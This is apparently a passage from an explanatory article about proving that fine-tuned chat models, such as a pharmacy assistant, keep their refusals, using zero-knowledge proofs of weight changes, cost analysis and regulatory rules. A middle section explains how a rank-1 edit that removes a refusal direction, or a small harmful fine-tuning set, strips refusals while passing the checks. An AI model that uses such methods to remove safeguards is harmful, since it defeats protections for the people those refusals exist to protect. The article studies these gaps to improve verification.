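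Incremental verification also needs a first proof to reuse, and researchers haven't proved that a chat model of this size refuses every request in a useful neighbourhood. Without that first proof, a developer can't benefit from making the second 2.4 times as fast.

When the pharmacy tests its updated assistant on a sample of prompts, it can reuse the old label for any answer that matches the base model's answer to the same prompt word for word. The pharmacy has to generate all the answers again, but human reviewers need to read only those that changed. This would save most of their time after an update that left most refusals unchanged.

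### Proving what kind of change an update made

Suppose a company sells the pharmacy a base model and permits only certain kinds of fine-tuning, but the pharmacy wants to keep its new weights secret. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) describes proofs designed for this situation.

1. The company publishes a commitment to the base model, a short code that fixes the weights without revealing them, much like a sealed envelope.
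2. The pharmacy fine-tunes the model and publishes a commitment to the new weights.
3. The pharmacy sends a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that the difference between the two models obeys the agreed limit and reveals nothing else about the weights.

The limit can apply to the Frobenius norm of the change to a matrix, the rank of that change, or the number of weights changed. A limit on rank suits LoRA because an adapter of rank 8 can't produce a change of rank higher than 8.

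To check the rank, Shang and colleagues turn each matrix into a polynomial. The entry in row i and column j, counting from zero, becomes the coefficient of XⁱYʲ. Take a change with the rows (1, 2) and (3, 6). It has rank 1, because the second row is three times the first, and its polynomial splits into a factor in X and a factor in Y:

1 + 2Y + 3X + 6XY = (1 + 3X)(1 + 2Y)

The pharmacy commits to the two factors before it knows which point the checker will choose. The checker then picks random values, say X = 2 and Y = 5, and the pharmacy proves the value of each committed polynomial at that point. Both sides equal 77, so the change passes. If the pharmacy had secretly changed the 6 to a 7, the matrix would have rank 2 and the left side would be 87 instead of 77. For a limit of rank r, the right side is a sum of r such products.

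A dishonest pharmacy could commit to other factors, but if the rank is too high, no choice of factors makes the two sides equal everywhere. The Schwartz–Zippel lemma shows that the two sides then agree at a random point with probability at most D/q, where D is the maximum degree of their difference and q is the number of possible values from which the checker draws X and Y. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix, D is 8,190, and the system uses a q of about 2²⁵⁶. The chance of accepting a false claim is then below 2⁻²⁴³, so checking one random point is enough.

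The check applies to the exact weights, so honest developers could fail it because of rounding errors, which usually raise the rank of a matrix. For example, a pharmacy that followed the rules might still fail if it adds its adapter to the original weights and rounds the result.

### What the proofs cost

Shang and colleagues tested the system on the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 after fine-tuning it with LoRA at rank 8. They limited the rank of the change to each of the 48 attention matrices, the norm of the change to each of the 24 feed-forward matrices, and the number of altered entries in the token embedding.

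| | Proof | Sending all the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 1.7 MB | 216 MB |
| Time to produce | 6.2 minutes | – |
| Time to check | 10.5 milliseconds | – |
| Reveals the changes to the weights | no | yes |

*Costs for the fine-tuned GPT-2, as Shang and colleagues report them.*

With the permitted rank lowered to 4, the system correctly rejected the change to every attention matrix. Producing a rank proof for one 4096 by 4096 matrix took 28.6 seconds. At that rate, an eight-billion-parameter model made entirely of such matrices would take about four hours, processed one at a time. These times are only a rough guide, because the prototype simulates part of the cryptography.

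The norm check is less convincing than the rank check. It multiplies the change by random vectors of plus and minus ones and accepts if every result is below a threshold. The proof of its reliability uses an inequality that limits how often a result is large, but it needs one that limits how often a result is small. The threshold also seems too high. With the stated settings of 40 random vectors and an error rate of 0.5%, it is 4.4 times the permitted norm. A change with 1.5 times the permitted norm, spread evenly over the matrix, should fail only about 13% of the time. Yet the paper reports that the system rejected 498 of 500 such changes, so the experiment may have used a different threshold.

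Shang and colleagues also prove that some limits on an update can't be verified with short proofs. Suppose the update may change up to a fixed fraction of the weights, in any way. If a single-message proof has to withstand a cheating prover with unlimited computing power, its length must grow in proportion to the number of parameters. The argument uses a known result about two people who each hold a long list and want to know whether the lists differ in few or many places. If one person can send the other only a single message, that message must be proportional in length to the lists. A short proof about the two models would give them a shorter message, which the result rules out.

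The theorem concerns the length of the proof, not the time to produce it, and it doesn't apply to systems that assume a cheating prover has limited computing power. Groth16, a general-purpose proof system that makes this assumption, can prove a limit on the norm with a 192-byte proof, but according to the paper, producing that proof for a single 4096 by 4096 matrix takes about 11 hours.

### A permitted change can still remove refusals

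As Shang and colleagues say, their proofs limit how the parameters change and not how the model behaves. A limit on rank alone offers almost no protection. Arditi and colleagues stopped 13 chat models from refusing harmful requests by suppressing one direction in the models' internal state. If r is a vector of length 1 in that direction, a developer can remove it from everything a matrix W produces by replacing W with

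W − rrᵀW

The change, −rrᵀW, has rank 1. A developer could make this change to every matrix that writes to the internal state, and each change would pass a check that its rank is at most 8.

Such a proof shows that refusals are preserved only if a certified region contains every change the limit permits. Suppose the region lets each weight in a matrix move by at least 0.01 in either direction. An update with a Frobenius norm of at most 0.01 must then be inside the region, because no single weight can have moved by more than 0.01. But this limit is far stricter than the region requires. If the change is spread evenly over the 16.8 million weights of a 4096 by 4096 matrix, each weight can move by only 0.0000024. A proof that each weight stayed within its own interval would suit a certified region better.

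The proof also covers only the committed weights. A pharmacy could commit to one model and run another on its website, so a regulator would need a separate proof that the answers come from the committed model.

### When a certified region pays for itself

Suppose it costs R to compute a certified region once, c to check an updated model fully, and p to keep an update inside the region, including any extra training time. After n updates, the pharmacy has spent R + np with the region or nc on full checks. The region is cheaper if

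n > R / (c − p)

If R is 100, c is 10 and p is 1, the right-hand side is 11.1, so the region first produces a saving at the twelfth update, when the pharmacy has spent 112 instead of 120. This result depends heavily on the costs of each update.

| Situation | c | p | First update at which the region is cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 | 1 | 12 |
| Incremental verification makes full checks 2.4 times as fast | 4.2 | 1 | 32 |
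| Training inside the region costs 6 more | 10 | 7 | 34 |
| One update in five fails its check, and each new attempt costs 20 to train | 17.5 | 1 | 7 |

*Illustrative costs with R = 100.*

As the last row shows, a pharmacy that uses a region never has to repeat training because of a failed check, since every update inside the region meets the certified limit. With full checks, a failure rate of one in five means an average of 1.25 attempts per successful update. At 30 per attempt for training and checking, each successful update comes to 37.5, which is 17.5 more than training once.

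If p is as large as c, the region never saves time. This could happen with small networks, because they are quick to check. In the digit tests by Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, work other than finding the region took about 14 of the extra seconds. If that work recurs at every update, the region would save time only when a full check takes more than 14 seconds.

The calculation also assumes that the specification stays the same. If the pharmacy adds a rule every six months and has to compute a new region each time, a region that needs twelve monthly updates to break even will always lose money. The formula also omits the possibility that a region may stop the assistant from learning the leaflets. The comparison is still hypothetical for a complete chat assistant, because no one can yet compute a useful region for one.

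### What regulators ask for after a modification

Regulators also have to choose between reviewing every update and approving a kind of update in advance. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices that use AI submit a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the plan should describe the modifications, explain how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assess their impact. The FDA reviews the plan when the manufacturer applies to market the device. The manufacturer can then make the modifications in the plan without a new submission for each one.

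Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance also explains when a modification still requires a new submission. The guidance isn't binding. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA as saying that such documents "do not establish legally enforceable responsibilities".

The pharmacy's assistant might not count as a medical device. If it did, a change control plan could cover fine-tuning on leaflets for new medicines and require each updated model to pass a test of 2,995 dose-change requests without a violation. The pharmacy would not have to make a regulatory submission for each update, but it would still have to run the test each time. The plan sets out how the manufacturer will check whether an update kept the refusals, and does not guarantee in advance that every permitted update will keep them.

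Under the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification uses more than one third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below this threshold. It published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on July 18, 2025, about two weeks before those obligations began to apply.

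The underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The one-third figure is an indicative criterion for that test. If the original compute is unknown, the company uses one third of a fixed amount, which the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives as 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk.

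A company that crosses the threshold generally has duties only for its modification, such as documenting the additional training data. If it modifies a model with systemic risk, it has to meet all the obligations for such models. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, explains that the original developer's own later fine-tuning never legally creates a new model, because it is part of the existing model's life cycle.

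The pharmacy's fine-tuning is far below the threshold. Fine-tuning takes about as much computation per token as pretraining, so for a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is about 5 trillion tokens of fine-tuning. Forty leaflets of 5,000 tokens each total 200,000 tokens, which is one 25-millionth of that.

Compute is a reasonable sign of whether a company has built something substantially new, but a poor guide to whether refusals survived. Qi and colleagues removed most of two models' refusals with a very small set of harmful examples, which takes almost no compute. The pharmacy's assistant could lose all its dose refusals the same way without the pharmacy reaching the compute threshold for becoming a provider.
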